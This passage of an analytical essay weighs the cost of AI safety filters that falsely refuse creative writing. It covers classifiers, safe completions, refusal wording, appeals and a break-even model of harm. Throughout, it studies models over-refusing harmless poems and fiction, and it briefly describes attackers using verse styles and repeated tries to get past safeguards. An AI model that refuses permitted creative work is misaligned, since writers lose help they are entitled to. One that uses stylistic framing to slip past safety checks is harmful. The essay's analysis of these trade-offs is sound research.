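The improvement was large, with the model answering 443 more harmless requests, but it also answered 64 more harmful ones. The researchers caution that their training sets also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not account for all of the improvement. They also used only one small model and one subject. Even a 4% refusal rate would be a nuisance for a crime writer, since most of their requests may resemble harmful ones.

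When the researchers replaced harmless answers from an outside dataset with answers they had checked from the model itself, refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

For verse, each pair would be two poems with the same form and similar imagery, only one of which asks for something dangerous. The developer would need many harmless poems, preferably from writers who had agreed to provide them. It might also need new pairs for every other style, since an attacker can switch to a style missing from the training data.

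A cheaper change is to rewrite the refusals in the training data. Kim and Kim, who found that stock apologies encourage false refusals, also varied the position of the apology and the wording of the explanation. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Refusals used in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then explanation | 39% | 2% and 2% |
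| Explanation, then apology | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Explanation only, in general terms | 66% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation only, naming the harmful act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

By analogy, when a model refuses a poem that asks for a poison recipe, the refusal should name the recipe, because naming "this kind of request" could teach the model that the poem was the problem. The last version doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, but the model also answered a few more harmful ones.

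### Restating the request in plain prose

A developer could also have one model restate the poem's request in a plain sentence and have the safeguard check only that sentence. In the study by Bisconti and colleagues, the catch rate was about 35 percentage points higher for prose than for machine-made verse, so a perfect restatement could raise the rate for verse by about that much. It would also remove the style gap, because the safeguard would receive the same words for a harmless poem as for its prose counterpart.

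Restatements won't be perfect, because a poem often has no single plain meaning. In an elegy, a widow may promise to follow her husband into the ground. A literal summary could present her grief as a suicide plan and the poet as a person at risk. Satire is even harder to summarise, because a summary that omits the irony makes a satirical call for violence look sincere.

Restating the task instead of the poem would help. "The user wants comments on the rhythm of a ballad about a poisoning" is plainly harmless, while "a woman poisons her husband" leaves out what the user wants. But some requests would stay ambiguous. When a poem ends in a question, the user may want another verse or a factual answer, and restating the request means choosing one.

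The developer also has to decide how to combine the restatement with any existing check on the verse. Suppose the existing check wrongly flags 6% of harmless poems, a check on the restatement wrongly flags 2%, and the mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Harmless poems refused | Effect on harmful poems |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either check flags the poem | 7.9% | Catches the most |
| Refuse only if both do | 0.12% | Misses everything that the verse check misses |
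| Use the restatement alone | 2% | Depends on how well the model decodes the poem |

Refusing a request only when both checks flag it would block the fewest harmless poems but leave the loophole open. In practice, both checks would probably misjudge the same dark poems. Restating every request also takes extra computing power, and a cheap model may not be able to restate figurative language accurately.

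Even in prose, safeguards can treat the same request differently depending on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information about igniting fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Restating both requests plainly might have led to the same decision on each, but the right decision depends on what someone could do with the answer.

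### Checking the answer

Checking the model's answer can allow a poem about a poisoning while blocking a working recipe for poison, whatever metre it is written in. Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates the request and answer together. It checks the answer in batches as the model writes and can stop the model partway through.

Judging a text while it is still being written is harder than judging a finished one. A thriller scene may open the same way whether or not a dangerous recipe follows, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If half of the scenes with a given opening turn out harmful, ordinary training teaches the classifier to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains its probe by giving most weight to the passages that the probe rates as most harmful. The probe can then rate an innocent opening as harmless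 even if the scene later becomes harmful, but training still penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless text.

The training also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that one alarming word is less likely to get a passage flagged. Suppose a score above 0 means harmful, and a line of verse has fifteen tokens that score −2 and one, "poison", that scores 8. The average is (15 × −2 + 8) ÷ 16, or about −1.4, so the line passes. A recipe for poison would score high on many tokens in a row, so its average would stay above 0.

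Writers would not get the full benefit from Anthropic's design, because the exchange classifier also checks the request by itself before the model starts writing. It could still block a harmless poem because of its wording. Checking the answer can cause false refusals too. If a novelist asks for a copy-edit of a chapter that contains a dangerous procedure, the answer will repeat the procedure and may be blocked, even though the novelist already has it.

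The published figures for these classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation added 23.7% to computing costs, and its successor adds about 1%, according to Anthropic. The 2026 study compared four designs, starting with its own version of the first generation:

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
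|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The final design was the cheapest and had the lowest rate of weaknesses, although it refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which let roughly 99% of those exchanges through.

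Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures are not very comparable. The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of all queries in a month when the system recorded its flags without enforcing them. The older design refused 0.073% of traffic in the 2026 comparison, and measured from that figure the drop is about a third.

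The refusal rate also depended heavily on where the researchers set the thresholds. They set them for the first two designs so that each would refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how well the designs resisted attack. The exchange classifier did better on both measures, which is good evidence that a better design can improve the trade-off between resisting attacks and refusing harmless work. The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. Testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even if the final design were as easy to break as the first.

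An average refusal rate of 0.05% limits how much harmless poetry these classifiers could refuse. If verse made up 1% of traffic and every refusal were of a harmless poem, they would wrongly refuse 5% of verse. If verse made up only 0.1%, they could wrongly refuse as much as 50%, so the average would be a very weak limit. The study also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had matched their refusal rates on ordinary conversations. The probe could also flag harmless fiction more often.

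### Writing the scene without the recipe

Stopping a dangerous answer still leaves the novelist without a scene. OpenAI's "safe completions", which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, train the model to give as much help as it safely can. Yuan and colleagues first show the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that earn a higher reward:

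reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a chemist makes a poison. With invented scores, the possible answers might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with a working recipe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Scene without the recipe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of literary quality can make up for a working recipe. A bare refusal also scores almost nothing.

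OpenAI also had to rewrite its rules on crime. Under the old policy, the model refused requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that too closely resembled them, as many requests for crime fiction do. The new policy prohibits answers that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". It allows a broad account of how car thieves work, which may be all a thriller needs.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two small models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with the older o3. Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illegal behaviour, without knowing which model had written them:

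| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Small models: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Small models: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. The comparison of small models is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Safe completions also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

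These results are encouraging, but the study did not separately test how the method handles fiction. In the automated grading, the small model's helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for prompts labelled malicious, but only slightly for harmless ones. The labelling tended to be cautious, so the malicious group may have included some legitimate requests.

An answer can also earn a high helpfulness score by offering good alternatives instead of doing what the user asked. A model might therefore respond to a request for a poisoning scene with a list of less violent plots. OpenAI could reduce this risk by scoring answers to creative requests on whether they keep the events and tone the writer asked for.

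A good answer leaves out the quantities and the order of steps but keeps the rest of the scene. An invented poison can have whatever symptoms the plot needs. But the missing detail is a real loss for a writer whose readers expect every technical detail to be right. The model should at least mention the omission, so that the writer doesn't think the procedure is complete.

Making refusals more helpful is a smaller improvement. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations as it answers so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. It aims not to change which requests the model refuses. A poet whose request was wrongly refused would get a more useful reply, but that reply would still be a false refusal.

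### What the developers promise writers

Anthropic and OpenAI both say in writing that they want their models to help with creative work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It is separate from the rules that train Anthropic's classifiers. It says that fiction, poetry and art "can have great value" even when they explore abuse, crime or torture. Claude has to weigh the value of creative work against the risk of people "using it as a shield".

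The constitution also lists faults that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid, including refusing to engage with fiction, judging a request by its superficial features, and giving a watered-down answer without telling the user why. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. For a murder ballad, that policy is probably to help, but for a weapon recipe it is to refuse, even if nearly everyone asking is honest.

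OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users freedom to "create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", with limits to reduce real harm. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. It restricted dangerous information but let the model transform such material if the user supplied it, which would cover the novelist's copy-edit. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the rules on fiction.

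These policies don't show how the models behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec. A model could score well overall on such tests and still do poorly on fiction.

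A policy for the model may also have no effect on the filters around it. The constitution lists refusing fiction as a fault, yet Claude Fable 5 still rejected the four game-design prompts, probably because of a separate classifier. A developer that wants to keep its promise to writers has to apply that promise to the classifiers' rules too.

### Fallbacks, appeals and settings for writers

Some mistakes will remain, but a developer can reduce their harm. A visible fallback to a weaker model, like the one on Fable 5, at least gives the writer a usable draft. If that model is worse at verse, though, a poet loses more than someone looking up a fact.

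Appeals would have to be quick, because a writer in the middle of a scene is unlikely to wait days for a decision. Writers would also have to know they could appeal and be willing to do so, just as library patrons benefited from the right to have a page unblocked only if they knew about it and were willing to ask. A button could immediately send the disputed request to a slower, more accurate classifier, with human review only if the writer wants it. The developer would need to limit the number of attempts, because an attacker could use the button to test one version of a request after another.

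Looser settings could prevent many of these disputes. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude turn on depictions of violence for fiction writing. A novelist could use a writing app with that setting without proving who they are, although the setting might not loosen Anthropic's separate classifiers.

A developer could also give verified users more freedom, as some already do in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved people who defend computer systems. A similar tier for writers could allow sexual scenes between adults, graphic violence and slurs in dialogue, which would answer many of the comedians' complaints. It should not allow working instructions for a weapon, so the check on answers would have to stay on for everyone. Otherwise, attackers would try to join the tier.

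Verification would reduce writers' privacy. Writers may have to show an identity document to prove their age, which could link their legal names to drafts about abuse, sex or politics. A separate company could check the document and tell the developer only that the user is an adult, but the writer would then have to trust that company too.

Professional status is even harder to verify fairly, because writers don't need a licence. Requiring a publishing contract or membership of a writers' union would favour people with established careers and exclude beginners, many self-published authors and people who write only for themselves. A limit based on age alone would be fairer to them, but a sixteen-year-old writing honestly about violence at home would still get the strictest filter.

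## How large is the cost, and when is it worth paying?

At ChatGPT's current scale, there could be about 43,000 to 15 million false refusals of creative requests a day. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-refusal rate, which nobody has measured reliably for creative work. Whether a developer should accept more false refusals depends on how many attacks the added defenses would stop and how much harm those attacks would have done.

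### How many creative requests there are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed use of OpenAI's consumer product up to July 2025. Users were then sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) gives a figure above 3 billion, but that figure includes business plans.

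ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). If the average user still sends as many messages, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day. That could be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It could also be too high, because ChatGPT had gained 200 million of those weekly users in two months, and newcomers may send fewer messages.

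The share of messages that are creative requests is harder to estimate. Writing of every kind made up 28% of messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, but more than half of that was editing or translating text the user supplied, and much of the rest was probably emails and essays. Games and role-play made up 0.4%. The low estimate here assumes that 1% of messages are creative requests.

The high estimate comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found requests for fiction in 34% of WildChat's 573,453 English conversations. A few very heavy users account for most of these requests, and counting only one conversation per user lowers the share to 7.1%. Even that may be high for ChatGPT as a whole, because the free chatbot required no account and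 so may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits.

The table multiplies these volumes by three assumed false-refusal rates. It also includes images, using ClawBeat's figure of 1.5 billion a week and assuming one request per image.

| Assumed volume | Requests a day | 0.1% refused | 1% refused | 5% refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 1% of messages | 43 million | 43,000 | 430,000 | 2.1 million |
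| Text, 7% of messages | 300 million | 300,000 | 3 million | 15 million |
| Images of every kind | 214 million | 214,000 | 2.1 million | 10.7 million |

Many of the images will be logos or retouched holiday photographs, so the last row overstates the effect on artists. All three rows leave out other companies' models. They also count every false refusal, not just those that hardening adds. If hardening raised the rate from 0.1% to 1%, the low estimate for text would be 387,000 extra refusals a day.

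The assumed refusal rates differ by a factor of 50 and the assumed shares of creative text by a factor of 7, so measuring the refusal rate would narrow the range most. OpenAI could probably do this fairly easily, because it already uses a classifier to sort messages into 53 categories, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down usage by topic, age and region. It could start by counting refusals in the creative categories, although someone would still have to check which refusals were mistakes.

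These refusals would fall unevenly. In WildChat, 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. If every conversation had the same risk of a false refusal, those people would get, on average, almost 200 times as many as the other 98%. Fiction may also carry a higher risk than other requests. Automatic moderation tools labelled 35% of the fiction conversations as toxic, compared with about 7% of the rest. Those labels are not refusals, and some were surely correct, but a developer that hardened its system against anything "toxic" would affect fiction far more than other uses.

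### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000,000 creative requests are attacks, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. For every million requests, it blocks 9.5 attacks on average and about 10,000 legitimate requests, so only about one in 1,050 blocked requests is an attack.

The same filter would look excellent in a laboratory test, only because the mix of requests would be different. Given 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, it would flag 950 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

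Catching more attacks barely helps. Catching all of them would stop only one more attack in every two million requests, and would still leave 10,000 false refusals per million. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless request in 100,000. A second, more careful check is more promising. If it cleared 99% of the mistaken flags and kept all the correct ones, about 100 false refusals per million requests would remain, and roughly one flag in 12 would be correct.

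A developer could still reasonably use a filter whose flags are wrong 99.9% of the time if the harm it prevents is serious enough. Ten thousand minor annoyances may be justified if they prevent a single massacre, but not if they only prevent nine rude poems.

### The break-even rule

Hardening is worth its cost when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it does to people with harmless requests. The harm it prevents is the number of extra attacks stopped times the harm each would have done. The cost is the number of extra false refusals times the cost of each. Rearranged, the condition is:

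harm per attack ÷ cost per false refusal > (added false-refusal rate × share of requests that are harmless) ÷ (added catch rate × share that are attacks)

The right-hand side is the number of extra false refusals for each extra attack stopped. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and hardening raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points and the false-refusal rate by 1 point. Out of ten million requests, 100 are attacks. Hardening stops 50 more of them and refuses about 100,000 more harmless requests, or about 2,000 for each extra attack stopped. The school filters in the Kaiser study blocked about 33 extra health sites for each extra pornographic site.

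The ratio depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the same filter, it would be 20 if one request in 1,000 were an attack and 200,000 if one in 10 million were. If a developer's estimate of the share of attacks could be off by a factor of 100, its estimate of the ratio could be too, however carefully it has tested the filter.

Developers also have to apply the rule separately to each increase in strictness. Suppose a developer has already reached a 95% catch rate and could reach 96% by refusing another 4% of harmless requests. The ratio for that last step is 400,000. It might look acceptable when averaged with the ratios for earlier steps, but the developer can keep the earlier gains without taking the last step.

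### What one false refusal costs

Some false refusals do almost no harm. Gupta and colleagues describe a WildChat user who revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations, and other people who asked for variations of one story for months. Someone who enjoys rewriting a prompt that often may not mind revising it again after a refusal. But WildChat users tended to write long, detailed prompts, and when a filter rejects a long prompt without explanation, the writer has to guess which part to change.

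The other possible losses are larger. A writer may settle for a weaker answer, or abandon the project. Here is one way to put a price on the average false refusal, with invented figures throughout:

| What the writer does | Share of false refusals | Cost each time | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request and succeeds | 80% | $1 (two minutes at $30 an hour) | $0.80 |
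| Accepts a weaker answer | 19% | $5 | $0.95 |
| Abandons the project | 1% | $500 | $5.00 |
| Average | | | $6.75 |

Nearly three-quarters of the total cost comes from the 1% who give up. The average would be less than $2 if nobody gave up, and more than $25 if 5% did. So a developer that wants to know what its filters cost should find out how often people abandon their work. A count of refusals doesn't measure this, and it also leaves out what people never ask for, such as the language that some Twitter users seem to have stopped using when AI moderation began.

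If each false refusal costs $6.75 and the filter makes 2,000 of them for every attack it stops, each attack stopped has to prevent at least $13,500 of harm. A developer can lower that threshold without making the filter more accurate. If a visible fallback to a good model cut the average cost of a false refusal to 50 cents, the threshold would fall to $1,000.

### How 22 writers reacted to refusals

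A refusal might occasionally benefit a writer, which would reduce the average cost. *Beyond Compliance* explored this with 22 creative writers aged 20 to 33. Each brought work in progress and three ordinary requests, one each for planning, drafting and reviewing. The researchers first let the chatbot answer, then instructed it to refuse.

Every writer read at least 18 refusals. The chatbot declined in a standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical tone, and in one version it first asked why the writer wanted help. It explained what an AI can't do and why the writer shouldn't rely on one for the task. It then suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting.

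Some refusals led writers to rethink their approach. One had planned to edit whatever the AI produced, but decided to look for other people's experiences first to make the writing more realistic. Another had wanted new ideas from the chatbot, but decided to think harder about existing material instead. A third had asked for feedback on a story about a real religion, and concluded that the AI might have steered it towards something readers would dislike.

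Other refusals only got in the way. One writer worried about giving up more easily if a refusal came at the start of a project, when ideas are least clear. Another said a refusal spoils the enjoyment when you already know what you want. The writers also disagreed about tone. Some wanted a neutral tool and disliked being scolded, others preferred something like a caring friend, and a few took harsh criticism as a challenge. Those who didn't accept a refusal tended to want to ignore it or use a different AI.

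These results don't justify a lower estimate of the harm safety filters do to writers. The researchers staged the refusals and told the writers about them in advance, partly so that nobody would mistake them for a malfunction. The chatbot's message was roughly that the writer would do better without it, whereas a safety filter's refusal arrives unannounced and implies that the request is dangerous, often without saying why. The study also recorded reactions in sessions that mostly lasted two to three hours, so it doesn't show whether anyone's finished work improved. If refusals do help some writers, a developer could offer them as a setting that writers switch on.

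### Weapons and dark themes

Rearranging the break-even rule also gives a limit on false refusals for each kind of harm. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that one request in 100,000 is an attack, that the defence raises the share of attacks caught by 50 percentage points, and that each false refusal costs $6.75. The harm figures are invented.

| What the attack would produce | Assumed harm prevented per attack stopped | Largest rise in false refusals worth accepting |
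|---|---|---|
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | $1,000,000 | 74 points |
| A script for defrauding someone | $1,000 | 0.074 points |
| A gruesome scene or cruel joke | $1 | 0.000074 points |

The first figure assumes that one unstopped attack in 100,000 leads to a disaster with 10,000 deaths, each counted as a loss of $10 million. The 74-point figure is too high to take literally, because if a model refused three poems out of four, rewording would stop working and each refusal would cost far more than $6.75. But 74 points is so far above the 1-point rise in the example that strict filters may be justified for weapons even if nearly all their flags are wrong.

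The case for the filter is less secure than it looks, because attacks that seek weapons of this kind may be much rarer than one creative request in 100,000. At one in 10 million, each attack would have to cause $1.35 million of harm to justify the 1-point rise in refusals, which is slightly more than the estimated harm. For a narrower filter that refused only another 0.1% of harmless requests, the threshold would be $135,000, well below the estimate. So a developer facing a catastrophic but very rare threat should be willing to spend a lot on making the filter accurate, rather than refuse poems about poisoners in general.

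Dark themes are different because the theme itself is usually harmless. A filter that blocks murder scenes stops no attacks unless some of those scenes contain usable instructions or threaten a real person, so it can catch 100% of violent scenes without preventing any harm. A developer that counts every blocked scene as a stopped attack will also overestimate how common attacks are, which makes the ratio of false refusals to stopped attacks look low. If 10% of creative requests counted as violations, the same filter would stop more than five of them for each false refusal, but this would be worthwhile only if stopping them prevented harm.

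This table omits some kinds of harmful creative requests, such as sexual stories about children and poems that threaten an ex-partner. These need their own rules and estimates of harm because they resemble neither a weapon recipe nor a gory thriller.

### If attackers or writers can go elsewhere

Stopping an attack prevents harm only if the attacker doesn't get the same help some other way. If one developer stops a group of attackers but 90% of them succeed with another company's model, the harm prevented falls by 90%, and the break-even ratio rises from 2,000 to 20,000. Anthropic's July filter had this weakness, since several other models could already find the software vulnerabilities that the filter kept Fable 5 from finding.

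Attackers can also stay and try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The harm per attack in the formula therefore has to include only the harm that the filter prevents altogether, which will be less than the catch rate suggests unless the developer also limits repeated attempts or suspends accounts.

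Writers can switch models too, which reduces what they lose when one refuses them. If switching halved that loss and 90% of attackers also switched, the threshold would be 2,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 10,000. But writers probably switch less readily than attackers. A person trying to make a weapon has a strong reason to test every available model, while a teenager with an idea for a poem may try one app and stop. A writer whose notes and drafts are all in one company's product also has more to move than an attacker with a single question.

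The case for hardening is therefore strongest for a model that can give dangerous help no other model can. Attackers it refuses can't get the same help elsewhere, while a novelist can get a passable chapter from many other models. That advantage lasts only until other models catch up. If all developers harden their models together, attackers and writers both lose their alternatives, so hardening prevents more harm but each false refusal also hurts writers more.

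### Three positions on acceptable cost

A cautious developer blocks broadly at launch and loosens its filters as they improve, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. The argument for this is that the developer doesn't yet know at launch how common attacks are, and that it can correct excessive refusals later, but nobody can undo a mass poisoning.

With the low text estimate and a 1-point rise, two months of caution would cause about 26 million extra false refusals, costing $174 million at the invented prices, and would stop about 12,900 attacks. If refinement then cut the extra refusals by nine-tenths, the initial caution might be easy to defend. If refinement never came, the extra refusals would reach 157 million in the first year. So this position needs a deadline, or at least a published false-refusal rate, to keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent. False refusals are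 also less reversible than this position implies, because a student who drops a story in October may not return to it when the filter improves in December.

People who put free expression first start from the writer's claim to speak. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that people need speech to become themselves, because it lets them develop a distinct perspective. Brown also considers users' right to receive information, which may make some forms of chatbot regulation illegitimate. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI similarly describes access to AI as something society should treat as "a basic right".

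It isn't obvious that a company violates such a right by declining to write a poem. Philosophers have traditionally understood free speech as protection against government interference. Brown explains that those who extend it to social media platforms cite the platforms' control over public attention and their law-like power over users. An AI developer has less of that power, since a writer it refuses can still write the poem and publish it elsewhere. Companies may also have expressive rights of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to display as expressive. Brown asks whether AI developers hold comparable rights, which could limit a government's power to make them answer.

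Brown argues that freedom of expression is valuable mostly because it lets people communicate with each other. On that view, a writer loses less when a model refuses to help with a draft than when a platform deletes a post, especially if nobody else would have read the draft. Gupta and colleagues suspect that some WildChat users generated stories only for themselves. But Shiffrin's argument also applies to private writing. Someone who writes about childhood abuse and shows it to nobody may gain a great deal from putting the experience into words.

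Brown also argues that a platform needs to justify making a post very hard to find, just as it would need to justify removing the post. A similar argument could apply to silent downgrades by AI models, which interfere with a writer's work without refusing anything.

Putting expression first means assigning a high cost to each false refusal. At $67.50, ten times the earlier figure, each attack stopped would have to prevent $135,000 of harm. The strict filter against fraud scripts falls even further short of that threshold, but the one against weapons still meets it and would fail only if each false refusal cost more than $500. Many people who value expression highly could therefore accept a narrow filter for weapons. Someone who thinks that no amount of prevented harm can justify refusing a harmless poem would have to reject any filter that ever refuses one.

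A third position is to scale strictness to severity, with the strictest filters for mass-casualty weapons and much looser ones for ordinary crime and dark themes. This follows most directly from the break-even rule. But a weapons filter still has to check every poem, so it can make mistakes on poems that have nothing to do with weapons. Developers may also be tempted to move more subjects into the strictest category.

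A more basic objection is that a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any filter, however unlikely the disaster is. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the 1-point rise passes as long as an unstopped attack has more than about a one in 7.4 million chance of causing it, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small. The developer should at least have to show that the specific tightening it proposes makes the disaster less likely. Under the $1 million assumption for weapons, the step from a 95% to a 96% catch rate would fail, because at a ratio of 400,000 it would need to prevent $2.7 million of harm per attack.

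All of this assumes that the losses have prices, and some arguably don't. Two minutes of typing has a market rate, but there is none for a survivor's first honest poem or a life lost to a weapon. Even without naming prices, a developer that adopts a filter with 2,000 false refusals for every attack stopped is acting as if stopping one attack were worth at least that many. It could ask writers and safety researchers directly, without dollar figures, whether they would accept that ratio for a given kind of harm.

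The ratio also doesn't show how the refusals are spread among writers. Two thousand false refusals might mean one each for 2,000 hobbyists, or 100 each for 20 people writing about racism or abuse, who may then be unable to use the tool at all. A developer could guard against this by setting a maximum false-refusal rate for each kind of writing and each group of writers, and keeping to it even when the overall calculation favours a stricter filter.
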